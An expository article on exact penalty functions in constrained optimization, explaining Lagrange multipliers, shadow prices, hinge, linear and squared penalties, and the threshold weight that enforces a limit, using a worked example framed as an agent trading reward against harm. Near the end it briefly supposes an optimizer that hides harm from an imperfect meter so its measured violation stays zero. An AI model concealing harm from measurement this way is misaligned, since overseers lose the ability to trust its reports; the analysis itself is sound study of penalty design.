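# Exact penalty functions and the weight at which a penalty acts as a hard constraint

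## Constraints, penalties and shadow prices

An optimization problem consists of a quantity to maximize and a set of options to choose from. A constrained problem adds a rule that excludes some of the options. For example, a factory maximizes profit under a cap on emissions, or a software agent maximizes its score under a cap on the damage it causes. Many optimization methods accept only a score to maximize, so engineers who use them include the cap in the score. They measure how far an option exceeds the cap, multiply that amount by a number called the penalty weight, and subtract the result from the score.

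Replacing a cap with a penalty can fail when the weight is small, because an option that breaks the cap may gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. For some penalties, there is a finite weight above which this never happens, and the best option under the penalty is then also the best option under the cap. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. If an agent earns reward for an activity and is penalized for the harm it does, whoever sets the weight needs to know when the penalty will stop the harm and when the agent will accept the penalty and carry on.

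### A worked example

One activity is enough to show both outcomes. Let x be the amount of the activity, zero or more, and suppose that each unit also does one unit of harm. The reward is

12x − x².

The first units bring in almost 12 apiece and later ones bring in less. The marginal reward, meaning the extra reward from a little more activity, is 12 − 2x, which falls to zero at x = 6. An optimizer with no limit to respect therefore picks x = 6 and earns 36. Now add a limit: x may not exceed 4. Reward is still climbing at that point, by 4 per unit, so the best permitted choice is x = 4 itself, with a reward of 32. The constraint is binding, which means that the optimum meets it with nothing to spare. (The limit, the marginal reward at the limit and the reward lost to the limit all come to 4. That is an accident of the numbers.)

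A limit of this kind is absolute. Stephen Boyd, in *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture07*, the transcript of a Stanford lecture, explains the rule by imagining three people who each propose a solution. He first dismisses anyone whose proposal breaks a constraint, however slightly, and then compares the rest on the objective. By this rule x = 4.01, which earns 32.04, loses to x = 4 and even to x = 1, which earns 11.

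Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004), in the textbook *Convex Optimization*, describe the same rule as a penalty shaped like a "brick wall", which is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. They write for minimization, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs. Penalty methods replace the wall with a finite penalty, and the outcome depends on that penalty's shape as well as its size.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

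The simplest replacement is a straight line. Subtract a fixed amount λ for every unit by which x exceeds 4 and, since a straight line carries on below the limit too, add λ for every unit by which x falls short of 4. This gives the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = 12x − x² − λ(x − 4), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. In general, if the reward is f(x) and a measured harm h(x) may not exceed c, the Lagrangian is f(x) − λ(h(x) − c). Each further constraint adds a term with its own multiplier.

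Once λ has a value, finding the best x is easy. Activity is worth expanding until the marginal reward has dropped to λ, so 12 − 2x = λ and x = 6 − λ/2. (This holds up to λ = 12, where activity reaches zero.) Putting that x back into the Lagrangian gives the best attainable total for each λ, which textbooks call the dual function:

g(λ) = 36 − 2λ + λ²/4.

Weak duality means that g(λ) is never below the best reward attainable under the limit. For any x within the limit, λ(x − 4) is zero or negative, so subtracting it cannot lower the total. In the example, g(0) is 36 and g(2) and g(6) are both 33, all above the constrained best of 32. Weak duality holds for every problem, including nonconvex ones.

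Strong duality is the further claim that the lowest value of g equals the constrained best. The two are equal here, since g is lowest at λ = 4, where g(4) = 36 − 8 + 4 = 32. Strong duality can fail, but the course slides *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, note that it usually holds for convex problems. A maximization problem is convex if the reward never bends upward and the permitted options form a set without gaps or dents. The slides add that Slater's condition, which is that at least one option satisfies the limit with room to spare, guarantees strong duality for a convex problem. The example meets this condition at x = 3.

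Complementary slackness follows from strong duality. In words, a constraint has a positive multiplier only if it is binding, and a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. In symbols, with stars marking the optimal values,

λ\*(x\* − 4) = 0.

This follows from strong duality, which implies that the constrained best, 32, equals g(λ\*). Since g(λ\*) is the largest value of the Lagrangian at λ\*, it is at least L(x\*, λ\*), which is 32 − λ\*(x\* − 4). This is at least 32 because x\* respects the limit. The chain of inequalities starts and ends at 32, so λ\*(x\* − 4) must be zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe illustrate this with blocks on springs between two walls, where the multipliers are the contact forces and a wall pushes on a block only if they touch.

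MIT's lecture notes *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025) give a test for convex problems that meet Slater's condition. A permitted point is optimal exactly when some nonnegative multiplier λ satisfies complementary slackness and makes the marginal reward equal to λ times the marginal harm. In the example, complementary slackness means that either λ = 0 or x = 4. If λ = 0, then 12 − 2x = 0 and x = 6, which breaks the limit. So x = 4, and λ = 12 − 8 = 4. If the limit were 7 instead, x = 6 would be optimal with one unit to spare, and λ would be 0.

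### The multiplier as a price

What does the number 4 measure? Suppose the designer loosens the limit from 4 to 4 + u, and let V(u) be the best reward attainable under the looser limit. This is the perturbation function. For u between 0 and 2 the optimizer goes all the way to the new limit, so

V(u) = 12(4 + u) − (4 + u)² = 32 + 4u − u².

Loosening the limit beyond u = 2 doesn't help, so V stays at 36. Up to that point the slope of V is 4 − 2u, which at u = 0 equals 4, the same as the multiplier. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel prove that in general, under strong duality, the multiplier is the rate at which the optimal value changes as the limit moves, provided that the optimal value changes smoothly there. The multiplier is thus the extra reward per unit of loosening, measured at the constrained optimum, and economists call it the shadow price of the constraint.

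Away from u = 0, the multiplier gives the bound V(u) ≤ 32 + 4u, whether the limit is tightened or loosened. Boyd, in *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture09*, calls this a pessimistic result, and the example shows why. Tightening the limit by one unit must lower V by at least 4, and it actually lowers V by 5, since the value at x = 3 is 27. Loosening it by one unit can raise V by at most 4, and it actually raises V by 3. A large multiplier guarantees that tightening the limit will hurt, but loosening it by a substantial amount may not help.

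Both figures apply when the optimizer starts again from scratch after the limit moves. In Boyd's example, a circuit designer receives another 50 milliwatts of power and reworks the whole circuit to use it. The shadow price is the gain after that redesign, which can differ a good deal from the effect of changing one number alone. Two limits may both be binding, but one with a large multiplier holds the optimizer back far more than one with a multiplier near zero.

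The word "price" can be taken literally. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a firm with a fixed amount of warehouse space. Under the original rule, the firm must fit inside that space. Under the Lagrangian, it may rent extra space at λ dollars per square meter and rent out any unused space at the same rate. In the worked example, at a price of 2 the firm expands to x = 5, rents one extra unit, and ends with 35 − 2 = 33. At a price of 6 it shrinks to x = 3, rents out one unit, and ends with 27 + 6 = 33. The shadow price is the price at which being allowed to trade space is worth nothing to the firm. Here that price is 4, at which the firm trades no space and ends with 32, the same as under the hard limit.

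### The hinge penalty

A designer who wants to enforce a limit has no particular reason to pay for unused room. The hinge penalty drops that half of the bargain. It is zero inside the limit and rises in a straight line beyond it, so the optimizer now maximizes

12x − x² − w·max(0, x − 4),

where w is the penalty weight.

Below the limit of x = 4 there is no penalty and the marginal reward is more than 4, so the optimum cannot lie there. Above the limit, each further unit of activity adds 12 − 2x in reward and w in penalty. These are equal at x = 6 − w/2, which is above the limit only if w is less than 4. If w is 4 or more, the marginal penalty exceeds the marginal reward everywhere above the limit, so the optimum is x = 4.

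| Weight w | Optimal x | Violation | Reward | Penalty paid | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 35.75 | 1.5 | 34.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 35 | 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 33.75 | 1.5 | 32.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The table shows that this agent gains by exceeding the limit when the weight is below 4. At w = 2, it exceeds the limit by one unit, incurs a penalty of 2, and ends up with 33, compared with 32 if it complies. From 4 upward, the penalty acts as a hard limit, so a weight of 100 gives the same behavior as a weight of 4. This threshold equals the Lagrange multiplier. An agent that exceeds the limit by u ends up with V(u) − wu, where V is the perturbation function. V has a slope of 4 at u = 0 and flattens as u increases, so the agent gains nothing from a violation if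 w is at least 4. Antczak proves a general version for convex problems, in which any weight above the largest multiplier is enough.

The penalty column shows that the amount a charge collects is a poor measure of how well it deters violations. The agent pays 1.5 at weights of both 1 and 3, although the violation is three times as large at a weight of 1. Total payments rise until w = 2 and then fall. Low payments may mean that the agent complies, or that the charge per unit of violation is low.

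The threshold of 4 is the marginal reward at the limit, the rate at which the agent gains by going slightly over, and it does not depend on how bad the harm is. Doubling the reward to 24x − 2x² leaves the limit and the harm unchanged but raises the marginal reward at x = 4, and so the threshold, to 8. A weight of 6, which enforced the limit before, now gives x = 4.5. A designer who sets the weight by how much a unit of harm matters may therefore choose a value above or below the threshold.

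Boyd tells his students that any solver for convex problems returns the optimal multipliers along with the solution, without extra computation. But this requires solving the constrained problem, which the penalty was supposed to replace. Without that solution, the designer has to estimate the multiplier or choose a weight larger than necessary to be safe.

The hinge penalty still works when its weight is larger than necessary because it has a corner. At x = 4 the penalty for one more unit jumps from zero to w, so the optimum can stay at the corner for a range of weights. If the designer added a tolerance, an amount of violation that goes unpenalized, the corner would move outward and the optimum would move with it. Nocedal and Wright note in the textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* that penalties with corners often yield the constrained solution in a single unconstrained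 optimization, but that the lack of smoothness can complicate the computation.

### Hinge penalties and linear charges

Descriptions of penalized objectives often conflate three formulas that behave differently. The hinge penalty applies only to harm beyond the limit. A linear penalty, w·x in the example, has no limit and applies to every unit of harm. The Lagrangian with its multiplier fixed at w applies a penalty of w(x − 4), which becomes a reward to the agent when x is below 4.

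| Form | Amount subtracted from reward | x at w = 2 | x at w = 4 | x at w = 6 | x at w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge penalty | w·max(0, x − 4) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Linear charge | w·x | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier fixed at w | w(x − 4) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The linear charge and the fixed Lagrangian always lead to the same choice, because they differ only by 4w, which does not depend on x. The hinge leads to that choice too for weights up to 4, but not above. With a weight of 6, the linear charge makes the agent stop at x = 3 even though the limit permits 4, because going from 3 to 4 earns 5 but incurs a charge of 6. The agent earns 27 when it could have earned 32 within the limit. This overcompliance gets worse as the weight increases, and at a weight of 12 the agent does nothing.

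Boyd makes the same point in *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture08*, also with a multiplier of six. He says that under a hard constraint, margins of 0.001 and 100 are equally good, and nobody who has written down the constraint has the right to prefer one over the other. In a Lagrangian, however, each unit of margin earns a subsidy of six, which is why the agent in the worked example stops at 3.

A linear charge brings x to the limit only when the weight is exactly 4. A lower weight produces violations, and a higher weight leaves some permitted activity unused. With a hinge, only a weight that is too low causes a problem in this example.

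Linear charges suit cases where every unit of harm matters and no particular level is special. Boyd's seventh lecture gives the example of an investor who has no fixed limit on risk and maximizes expected return minus a weight times the variance of the return. The weight reflects how much return the investor would give up for less risk, and varying it traces out the whole range of sensible portfolios.

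When the options don't lie along a smooth curve, there may also be no weight at which a linear charge selects the best option within a limit. Suppose an agent has only three options: do nothing, for no harm and no reward; follow a modest plan, for a harm of 4 and a reward of 10; or follow an aggressive plan, for a harm of 8 and a reward of 40. With harm limited to 4, the agent would choose the modest plan. Under a linear charge, the modest plan beats doing nothing only if the weight is below 2.5, and beats the aggressive plan only if the weight is above 7.5, so no weight selects it. Boyd draws a similar case in the seventh lecture, a sensible compromise between two objectives that no choice of weights can reach. A hinge penalty selects the modest plan at any weight above 7.5, because the modest plan incurs no penalty and the aggressive plan incurs a penalty of four times the weight.

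Strong duality fails in this three-option problem. The lowest value of the dual function is 20, at a multiplier of 5, while the best reward under the limit is 10. Boyd and Vandenberghe interpret this difference, the duality gap, as what a firm would gain from being allowed to buy and sell violations at the prices least favorable to it. When there is such a gap, no linear price can enforce the limit, but the hinge still can because it never rewards the agent for staying below the limit.

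All three formulas coincide if the limit is zero and the measured harm cannot be negative. Every unit of harm is then a violation, and harm cannot fall below the limit to earn a credit. If the limit in the worked example were zero, the hinge, the linear charge and the fixed Lagrangian would all give x = 6 − w/2 for weights up to 12 and x = 0 for larger weights. Many prohibitions have this form, such as a charge for each forbidden action that an agent takes, and for those the choice of formula makes no difference. The choice matters when the measure can go below zero. A factory that pays a linear charge on its net emissions can earn money by absorbing more than it emits, but under a hinge at zero it gains nothing by going below zero.

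## Theorems on the finite weight that enforces a constraint

In the worked example, the hinge penalty enforces the limit at any weight at or above the Lagrange multiplier, which is 4. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have worked out how far this result extends and what replaces the multiplier when there are several limits or the problem is not convex. They have also worked out how to bound the threshold weight without first solving the constrained problem.

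### From the big-M method to calmness

The oldest exact penalty is probably the big-M method of linear programming (maximizing a linear reward under linear constraints). A solver needs a starting point that satisfies every constraint, and the big-M method avoids a separate search for one by adding an artificial variable to each constraint to absorb any violation. It then subtracts M times the sum of these variables from the reward. If M is large enough, all the artificial variables are zero at the optimum. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, could not trace the method's origin. The earliest account he found was by Charnes, Cooper and Henderson, and he was unsure whether it inspired the later work.

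In *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, Mangasarian (1983) remarked that nobody seemed to have specified how large a penalty weight is large enough, even for linear programs. He showed that the big-M problem is equivalent to a hinge penalty problem. Each unit of an artificial variable adds M to the objective, so at the optimum the variable takes the smallest value that offsets the constraint violation, which is the size of the violation itself. Any threshold for the hinge penalty weight is therefore also a threshold for M.

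Two papers from 1967 extended the idea to nonlinear problems. In *The method of “penalties” in convex programming*, Eremin (1967) proved that a finite weight is enough in a convex problem if it exceeds a certain measure of the size of the multipliers. Some authors date the paper to 1966, perhaps because he submitted it in May of that year. In *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, Zangwill (1967) showed that a problem with a concave reward reduces to one unconstrained maximization, or at most a finite number of them. Instead of multipliers, his threshold uses an option that satisfies every limit with room to spare. Burke considers Zangwill's result somewhat deeper because it can also be used to prove that multipliers exist.

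Later authors weakened the assumptions. Pietrzykowski treated nonconvex problems in 1969, and Charalambous allowed several ways of combining violations in 1978. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, covered every norm and replaced Pietrzykowski's condition on the constraints with a weaker one. Clarke showed that a property called calmness guarantees that some finite weight enforces the constraints, and Burke proved the converse in 1991, that such a weight exists only if calmness holds.

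### The proof for one limit

Take a convex problem that meets Slater's condition, with reward f(x), measured harm h(x) and limit c. Let x\* be the constrained optimum and λ its multiplier. Suppose that the penalty weight w is greater than λ, and let x be any option that breaks the limit, so that its violation v = h(x) − c is positive. Its score under the hinge penalty is f(x) − wv, and four steps show that this is less than f(x\*):

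1. f(x) − wv < f(x) − λv, because w is greater than λ and v is positive.
2. f(x) − λv = L(x, λ), because beyond the limit the Lagrangian and the hinge subtract the same thing.
3. L(x, λ) ≤ g(λ), because the dual function g(λ) is the largest value that the Lagrangian takes at λ.
4. g(λ) = f(x\*), by strong duality.

The penalty is zero for every option within the limit, including the constrained optimum x\*, so the highest score among these options is f(x\*). Every violating option scores less. The penalized and constrained problems therefore have the same optima.

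The same steps show that a violating option scores at most f(x\*) − (w − λ)v, so its score falls below f(x\*) by at least the weight minus the multiplier for each unit of violation. In the worked example with w = 6, x = 5 must score at least 2 below f(x\*) = 32, and it scores 35 − 6 = 29.

Only the fourth step uses convexity, to get strong duality. Mangasarian proves the theorem for convex problems under a relaxed form of Slater's condition, which requires an option that satisfies all the constraints, but only the nonlinear ones strictly. A linear program then needs no condition beyond having a solution.

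Some problems have more than one multiplier. The proof works with any of them, so the smallest gives the threshold. Suppose that reward rises by 10 per unit up to the limit and by 3 per unit beyond it. Every number from 3 to 10 is then a valid multiplier, because tightening the limit lowers the reward by 10 per unit, while loosening it raises the reward by only 3. The hinge penalty applies only beyond the limit, so any weight above 3 enforces the limit.

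The theorem also has a converse, which is useful to someone who has only the optimizer's answer. If the answer respects the limit, it is a constrained optimum whatever the weight, because it scores at least as well as every other permitted option and none of them incurs a penalty. It is harder to guarantee in advance that the answer will respect the limit. Zangwill could guarantee this for a point that is optimal at a single weight, but he assumed that the constrained problem has a solution. Han and Mangasarian dropped that assumption but required the same point to be optimal at every weight above some value. Mangasarian later needed only one weight and did not assume that a solution exists, but his threshold is larger and, he concedes, hard to compute.

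### Ties at the threshold

The proof requires w to be strictly greater than λ. In the problem of maximizing x subject to x ≤ 0, for example, λ is 1 because relaxing the limit by one unit raises the maximum by one unit. With a hinge penalty at w = 1, the score is x − max(0, x), which is zero for every x ≥ 0, so violations of any size score as well as x = 0. At w = 1.001, every violation scores below zero, so x = 0 is optimal. At w = 0.999, the score grows without bound as x increases, so no maximum exists.

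The worked example has no such tie. At w = 4, an option that exceeds the limit by u scores 32 − u², which is below 32 for every positive u. Each extra unit of activity in this example earns less than the last, while in the linear problem every unit earns the same. Dolgopolik (2016) shows in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* that, in general, the constrained optimum is always among the best options exactly at the threshold, but may tie with options that break the limit.

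### Several limits

With several limits, a designer must combine the violations into one number before multiplying by w. The designer can add them up, take only the largest, or take the square root of the sum of their squares. Each of these is a norm, a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers, and the threshold depends on which one the designer picks.

Let the violations be v₁, v₂ and so on, with multipliers λ₁, λ₂ and so on. By the same argument as before, a violating option can earn at most

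λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …

more than the constrained optimum. The penalty must exceed this sum for every possible pattern of violations. The weight therefore has to exceed the largest value the sum can take when the combined violation equals 1. Mathematicians call that value the dual norm of the multipliers, and Han and Mangasarian proved that it gives a sufficient weight for any norm.

If the penalty adds up the violations, a unit of violation improves the objective most when it all falls on the constraint with the largest multiplier, so the dual norm is the largest multiplier. If only the worst violation counts, violating every constraint by one unit incurs the same penalty as violating one, so the dual norm is the sum of the multipliers. If the penalty is the square root of the sum of squared violations, the dual norm is the same function of the multipliers.

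For example, we can add a second activity y to the first, with reward 5y − y² and a limit of 2. Its marginal reward at that limit is 5 − 4 = 1, so the two multipliers are 4 and 1. The constrained optimum is x = 4 and y = 2, with a reward of 32 + 6 = 38.

| Violations combined by | Threshold weight | Optimum at w = 3 | Optimum at w = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding them | 4 | x = 4.5, y = 2 | x = 4, y = 2 |
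| Root of the sum of squares | √17, about 4.12 | x = 4.54, y = 2.14 | x = 4, y = 2 |
| Counting only the largest | 5 | x = 4.5, y = 2.5 | x = 4.125, y = 2.125 |

At a weight of 4.5, the penalty on the worst violation fails to enforce the limits, while the other two penalties succeed. Exceeding only the first limit by t improves the objective by 4t − t² but incurs a penalty of 4.5t, which is a net loss. Exceeding the second limit by t as well adds no penalty, because the worst violation is still t, and it raises the total improvement to 5t − 2t². This is more than 4.5t for small t, so violating both limits gives a net gain.

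The gap between the required weights widens with the number of limits. If a hundred limits each have a multiplier of 1, a weight just above 1 is enough when the penalty adds the violations, while a penalty on the worst violation alone may need a weight of 100. A designer can also give each limit its own weight and add the weighted violations. Han and Mangasarian show that it is then enough for each weight to exceed the multiplier of its own limit, so a limit with a small multiplier doesn't need the weight required by the one with the largest.

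Han and Mangasarian also allow the penalty to be any convex curve that starts at zero with a positive slope, and they divide the threshold by that starting slope. A penalty of w(v + v²) therefore has the same threshold as the plain hinge. A penalty of wv² starts with a slope of zero, so the theorem does not cover it.

### A formula that does not need convexity

When a problem is not convex, strong duality may fail, and the multiplier may not indicate the threshold weight. The threshold is still determined by the perturbation function V(u), the best reward attainable with a violation of up to u.

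An option with a violation of u earns at most V(u) and pays wu. It cannot beat the constrained optimum, which earns V(0), if

w ≥ (V(u) − V(0)) / u.

If w is below this ratio for some u, then some option with a violation of at most u beats the constrained optimum. The threshold weight is therefore the largest value of the ratio over all positive u or, if there is no largest value, the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. Dolgopolik writes the same formula in terms of options, as the largest value of a violating option's extra reward divided by its violation. A finite weight enforces the limit if and only if this value is finite.

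The ratio is the average reward per unit of violation. In the worked example it is 4 − u for violations up to 2, and it keeps falling after that. It approaches 4 as u shrinks to zero but never reaches it, so no violation ties at w = 4. In the problem of maximizing x, the ratio equals 1 at every u, so every violation ties at w = 1.

In a convex problem V is concave, so the ratio is highest for the smallest violations and the formula reduces to the slope of V at zero. Without convexity, the ratio may be highest for a large violation. For the agent with three plans, V stays at 10, the reward of the modest plan, until u reaches 4, and then jumps to 40, the reward of the aggressive one. The slope of V at zero is zero, so a designer who looked only at slightly looser limits would conclude that the limit doesn't reduce the reward, but the threshold is (40 − 10)/4 = 7.5.

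The formula is simple when violations cannot be arbitrarily small. Suppose an agent's total reward always lies between 0 and 100, and its violation is the number of forbidden actions it takes. The smallest nonzero violation is then 1 and the largest possible gain from violating the constraint is 100, so any weight above 100 is enough, whether or not the problem is convex.

Below the threshold, raising the weight at least never makes matters worse. Let a be an optimum at weight w₁ and b an optimum at a higher weight w₂. Since a is best at w₁ and b is best at w₂,

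f(a) − w₁v(a) ≥ f(b) − w₁v(b),

f(b) − w₂v(b) ≥ f(a) − w₂v(a).

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves (w₂ − w₁)v(a) ≥ (w₂ − w₁)v(b), so the violation at b is no larger than the violation at a. Dolgopolik includes this among his basic results. He also includes the result that if an optimum satisfies the limit at some weight, the optima at all higher weights do too. A designer who can run the optimizer repeatedly can therefore raise the weight until the answer satisfies the limit, without knowing the threshold.

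### Calmness

If the reward has an upper bound, the ratio of gain to violation stays bounded for large violations, because the gain is bounded and the violation is not small. The ratio can grow without limit only as the violation approaches zero, and it does so if V rises infinitely steeply at u = 0. Calmness rules this out, so the largest ratio is finite.

Burke (1991), in *Calmness and Exact Penalization*, credits the idea to Rockafellar and its first appearance in print to Clarke. Restated for the maximization of reward under one limit, a problem is calm at x\* if there are two numbers, a modulus a and a radius r, with the following property. Whenever an option x lies within distance r of x\* and becomes permitted after loosening the limit by u,

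f(x) ≤ f(x\*) + a·u.

Near the optimum, loosening the limit improves the objective by at most *a* per unit. The worked example is calm with a modulus of 4.

Theorem 2.1 in Burke's longer paper states that a problem is calm at x\* with modulus a and radius r if and only if x\* is the best option within distance r under a hinge penalty of weight a. If so, x\* is also the best option within that distance at every higher weight. The proof for a single constraint takes a few lines.

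Any option x within distance r becomes permitted once the limit loosens by its violation v(x). If the problem is calm, it follows that f(x) ≤ f(x\*) + a·v(x). Then f(x) − a·v(x) ≤ f(x\*), so x does not beat x\* under the penalty. Conversely, if no option within distance r beats x\* under the penalty, then f(x) ≤ f(x\*) + a·v(x) for every such x. If loosening the limit by u permits x, then v(x) ≤ u, so f(x) ≤ f(x\*) + a·u and the problem is calm.

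Clarke had already proved that calmness implies a finite weight. Burke proved the converse and showed that the modulus of calmness equals the weight. He acknowledges that Thibault's 1975 thesis contains similar equivalences. The converse makes calmness a necessary condition, so any proof that a hinge penalty is exact near an optimum also proves that the problem is calm there.

The theorem is local, so it guarantees the best option only within some radius. In an example from Dolgopolik, restated here for maximization, the limit is 0 and the reward is x up to the limit and x² + 2x beyond it. At a weight of 3, an option beyond the limit scores x² − x. This is negative for x between 0 and 1, so x = 0 is the best option within distance 1, but options with x above 1 score higher. A weight of 5 widens the radius to 3. The reward has no upper bound and its slope keeps increasing, so no weight makes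 the radius infinite. At a weight of exactly 2, the score beyond the limit is x², so x = 0 is not the best option even locally.

With a single limit, calmness fails only at exceptional values of the limit. Loosening the limit can never lower the best attainable reward, so V never decreases, and by a classical theorem such a function has a finite slope almost everywhere. The problem is calm wherever the slope is finite. Burke uses this argument to show, under mild continuity conditions, that calm problems lie arbitrarily close to any problem with a finite number of limits. So if a limit has no finite threshold, some slightly different limit does. The theorem gives no bound on the threshold at the new limit, which may be very large near a point where V is infinitely steep.

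A designer can check other conditions at a single point. Pietrzykowski required the binding constraints to be independent, meaning that no constraint's gradient is a linear combination of the others' gradients. For limits on harm, Han and Mangasarian require only that some small change to x\* would reduce every binding harm at once. They describe this as the minimum requirement for a problem to be numerically well posed, because it holds exactly when the permitted options change stably under small changes to the constraints. They also show that the dual norm of the multipliers remains a valid threshold near a nonconvex optimum if the Lagrangian curves downward at x\* in every direction that, to first order, respects the limits and loses no reward.

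### Bounding the threshold from one compliant option

All of these formulas depend on the constrained optimum, which the designer usually doesn't know. In a convex problem, any option strictly within the limit gives an upper bound on the multiplier.

Let z be such an option, and let s = c − h(z) be its room to spare. The Lagrangian at z is f(z) + λs, because it credits z for the unused room. By strong duality this cannot exceed f(x\*), so f(z) + λs ≤ f(x\*), and therefore

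λ ≤ (f(x\*) − f(z)) / s.

The bound is the reward an option gives up divided by the room it leaves before the limit. In the worked example, x = 2 earns 24 − 4 = 20 and leaves 2 units of room, so the bound is (32 − 20)/2 = 6. Any weight above 6 enforces the limit, although 4 is enough. Options closer to the limit give tighter bounds: 5 for x = 3 and 4.1 for x = 3.9.

The bound still contains f(x\*). Mangasarian notes that in practice f(x\*) must be replaced by an estimate, which to be safe must not be too low. If the designer knows only that the reward cannot exceed 36, then x = 2 gives (36 − 20)/2 = 8, while x = 3.9 gives (36 − 31.59)/0.1 = 44.1. Moving closer to the limit no longer helps, because the error in the estimate is divided by less and less room. With this estimate, x = 2 gives the smallest bound.

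Zangwill's original bound adds 1 to the reward given up, which makes the bound 6.5 at x = 2. The extra 1 makes the bound depend on whether the designer counts reward in dollars or cents. Mangasarian proved that the multiplier bound holds without it. With several limits, he divides by the smallest amount of room that z leaves on any of them, and the result bounds the largest multiplier. The same derivation bounds the sum of the multipliers, so it covers penalties on the sum of the violations and penalties on the largest violation. In the example with two activities, x = 2 and y = 0 leave 2 units of room on each limit and earn 20, so the bound is (38 − 20)/2 = 9, while the sum of the multipliers is 5.

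The formula requires convexity. For the agent with three plans, doing nothing earns 0 and leaves 4 units of room, so the formula gives (10 − 0)/4 = 2.5. The true threshold is 7.5, so a designer who used the formula would choose a weight at which the agent picks the aggressive plan. In a convex problem, the loss from tightening a limit is a guide to the gain from loosening it, because V never bends upward. In the three-plan problem, V jumps upward beyond the limit, and its values within the limit don't reveal the jump.

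A result of Clarke's gives a safer bound for nonconvex problems if the designer can bound how fast reward changes. Suppose that reward f changes by at most K per unit of distance between options, and that the penalty on an option x is w times its distance d from the nearest permitted option p. Then f(x) ≤ f(p) + Kd and f(p) ≤ f(x\*), so f(x) − wd < f(x\*) whenever w > K and d > 0.

Most designers penalize a measured violation rather than a distance, so they must also know how the two relate. If every option with a violation of v lies within κv of a permitted option, then a weight above Kκ is enough. In the worked example, violation and distance are equal, so κ is 1. Reward never rises faster than 12 per unit, so K is 12 and the bound is also 12, three times the true threshold. If the designer measured the same harm in units ten times as large, each unit of violation would correspond to ten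 units of activity, so κ would be 10 and the bound would be 120.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems compare the best options under two objectives, so they describe an optimizer that finds the best option. Suppose an optimizer instead stops at an option whose score is within e of the best. In a convex problem, each unit of violation worsens the score by at least w − λ, so the violation can be as large as e/(w − λ) but no larger. For e = 0.1 in the worked example, the violation is at most 0.05 at a weight of 6 and at most 1 at a weight of 4.1. All weights above the threshold are equivalent for an exact optimizer, but a larger weight gives a stronger guarantee for an approximate one, as long as it does not make the search less accurate. In a nonconvex problem, the search may also settle on an option that breaks the limit and is better only than its neighbors.

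The proofs also assume that the reward is known. Every version of the threshold depends on the reward that violations would earn, including violations the designer has never observed. If the optimizer discovers a new option that earns 50 for a violation of 2, the threshold in the worked example rises from 4 to (50 − 32)/2 = 9, and a weight of 6 no longer enforces the limit.

Finally, the theorems concern the measured violation. Suppose that a meter registers only 80 percent of the harm in the worked example. The penalty then enforces 0.8x ≤ 4, and the optimizer chooses x = 5, one unit over the true limit. No weight corrects this, because the measured violation is already zero. Now suppose that the meter is accurate except that the optimizer can hide harm from it, and that each hidden unit worsens the objective by 1. At any weight above 1, this is less than the penalty for a measured violation,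 so the optimizer would go to x = 5.5 and hide the extra 1.5 units. The measured violation would be zero at a weight of 2 or of 2,000.

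## Counterexamples in which a finite weight fails

In the worked example, a hinge penalty with a weight of 4 or more keeps the agent at the limit. Changing the penalty's shape or the agent's options can raise that threshold or make every finite weight too small.

### Squared penalties

Many engineers penalize the square of the violation. In the worked example, the agent then maximizes

12x − x² − w·max(0, x − 4)².

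By exceeding the limit by v, the agent gains 4v − v² in reward and pays wv². The difference is largest at

v = 2/(1 + w).

The violation is 1 at w = 1, 0.2 at w = 9 and 0.02 at w = 99. It shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero.

The squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so a very small violation incurs almost no penalty, while the reward for it is still 4 per unit. Even at w = 1,000, a violation of 0.001 adds about 0.004 to the reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.001. To enforce the limit, w would have to be at least (4v − v²)/v² = 4/v − 1 for every possible violation v, and this grows without bound as v shrinks.

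Other smooth penalties fail for the same reason, as Nocedal and Wright prove in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. A smooth penalty that is never negative and equals zero at the limit has its minimum there, so its slope there is zero. The limit can then be the best choice only if the slope of the reward there is also zero, which means the shadow price is zero. Dolgopolik gives a similar argument for a much wider class of problems.

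A penalty on the total excess over time can be too weak near the limit, even if it is proportional to the excess at each moment. Suppose a factory's emissions must stay under 4 at every moment, and at time t they are x − t², with t running from −1 to 1. If the peak, x, exceeds the limit by a small amount v, the excess is slight and brief, and its total over time is (4/3)v^1.5, which shrinks faster than v. With the reward from the worked example and a weight of 30 on the total, the factory exceeds the limit by about 0.0044, and no finite weight brings this to zero. Conn and Gould (1987), in *An Exact Penalty Function for Semi-Infinite Programming*, attributed the failure of an earlier penalty of this kind to the same weakness and fixed it by dividing the total excess by the length of time spent over the limit. Here this gives an average excess of (2/3)v, and any weight of 6 or more enforces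 the limit.

Algorithm designers use squared penalties anyway, because standard gradient methods work on smooth functions. With a hinge, the corner can slow convergence near the solution, which Burke says has made exact penalties controversial among algorithm designers. A small leftover violation v may also be acceptable, and it can be used to estimate the threshold weight for a hinge. At the optimum, the marginal penalty 2wv equals the marginal reward, which is 3.6 at w = 9 and 3.96 at w = 99. As w grows, this value approaches the multiplier, 4, so a few runs with a squared penalty are enough for an estimate.

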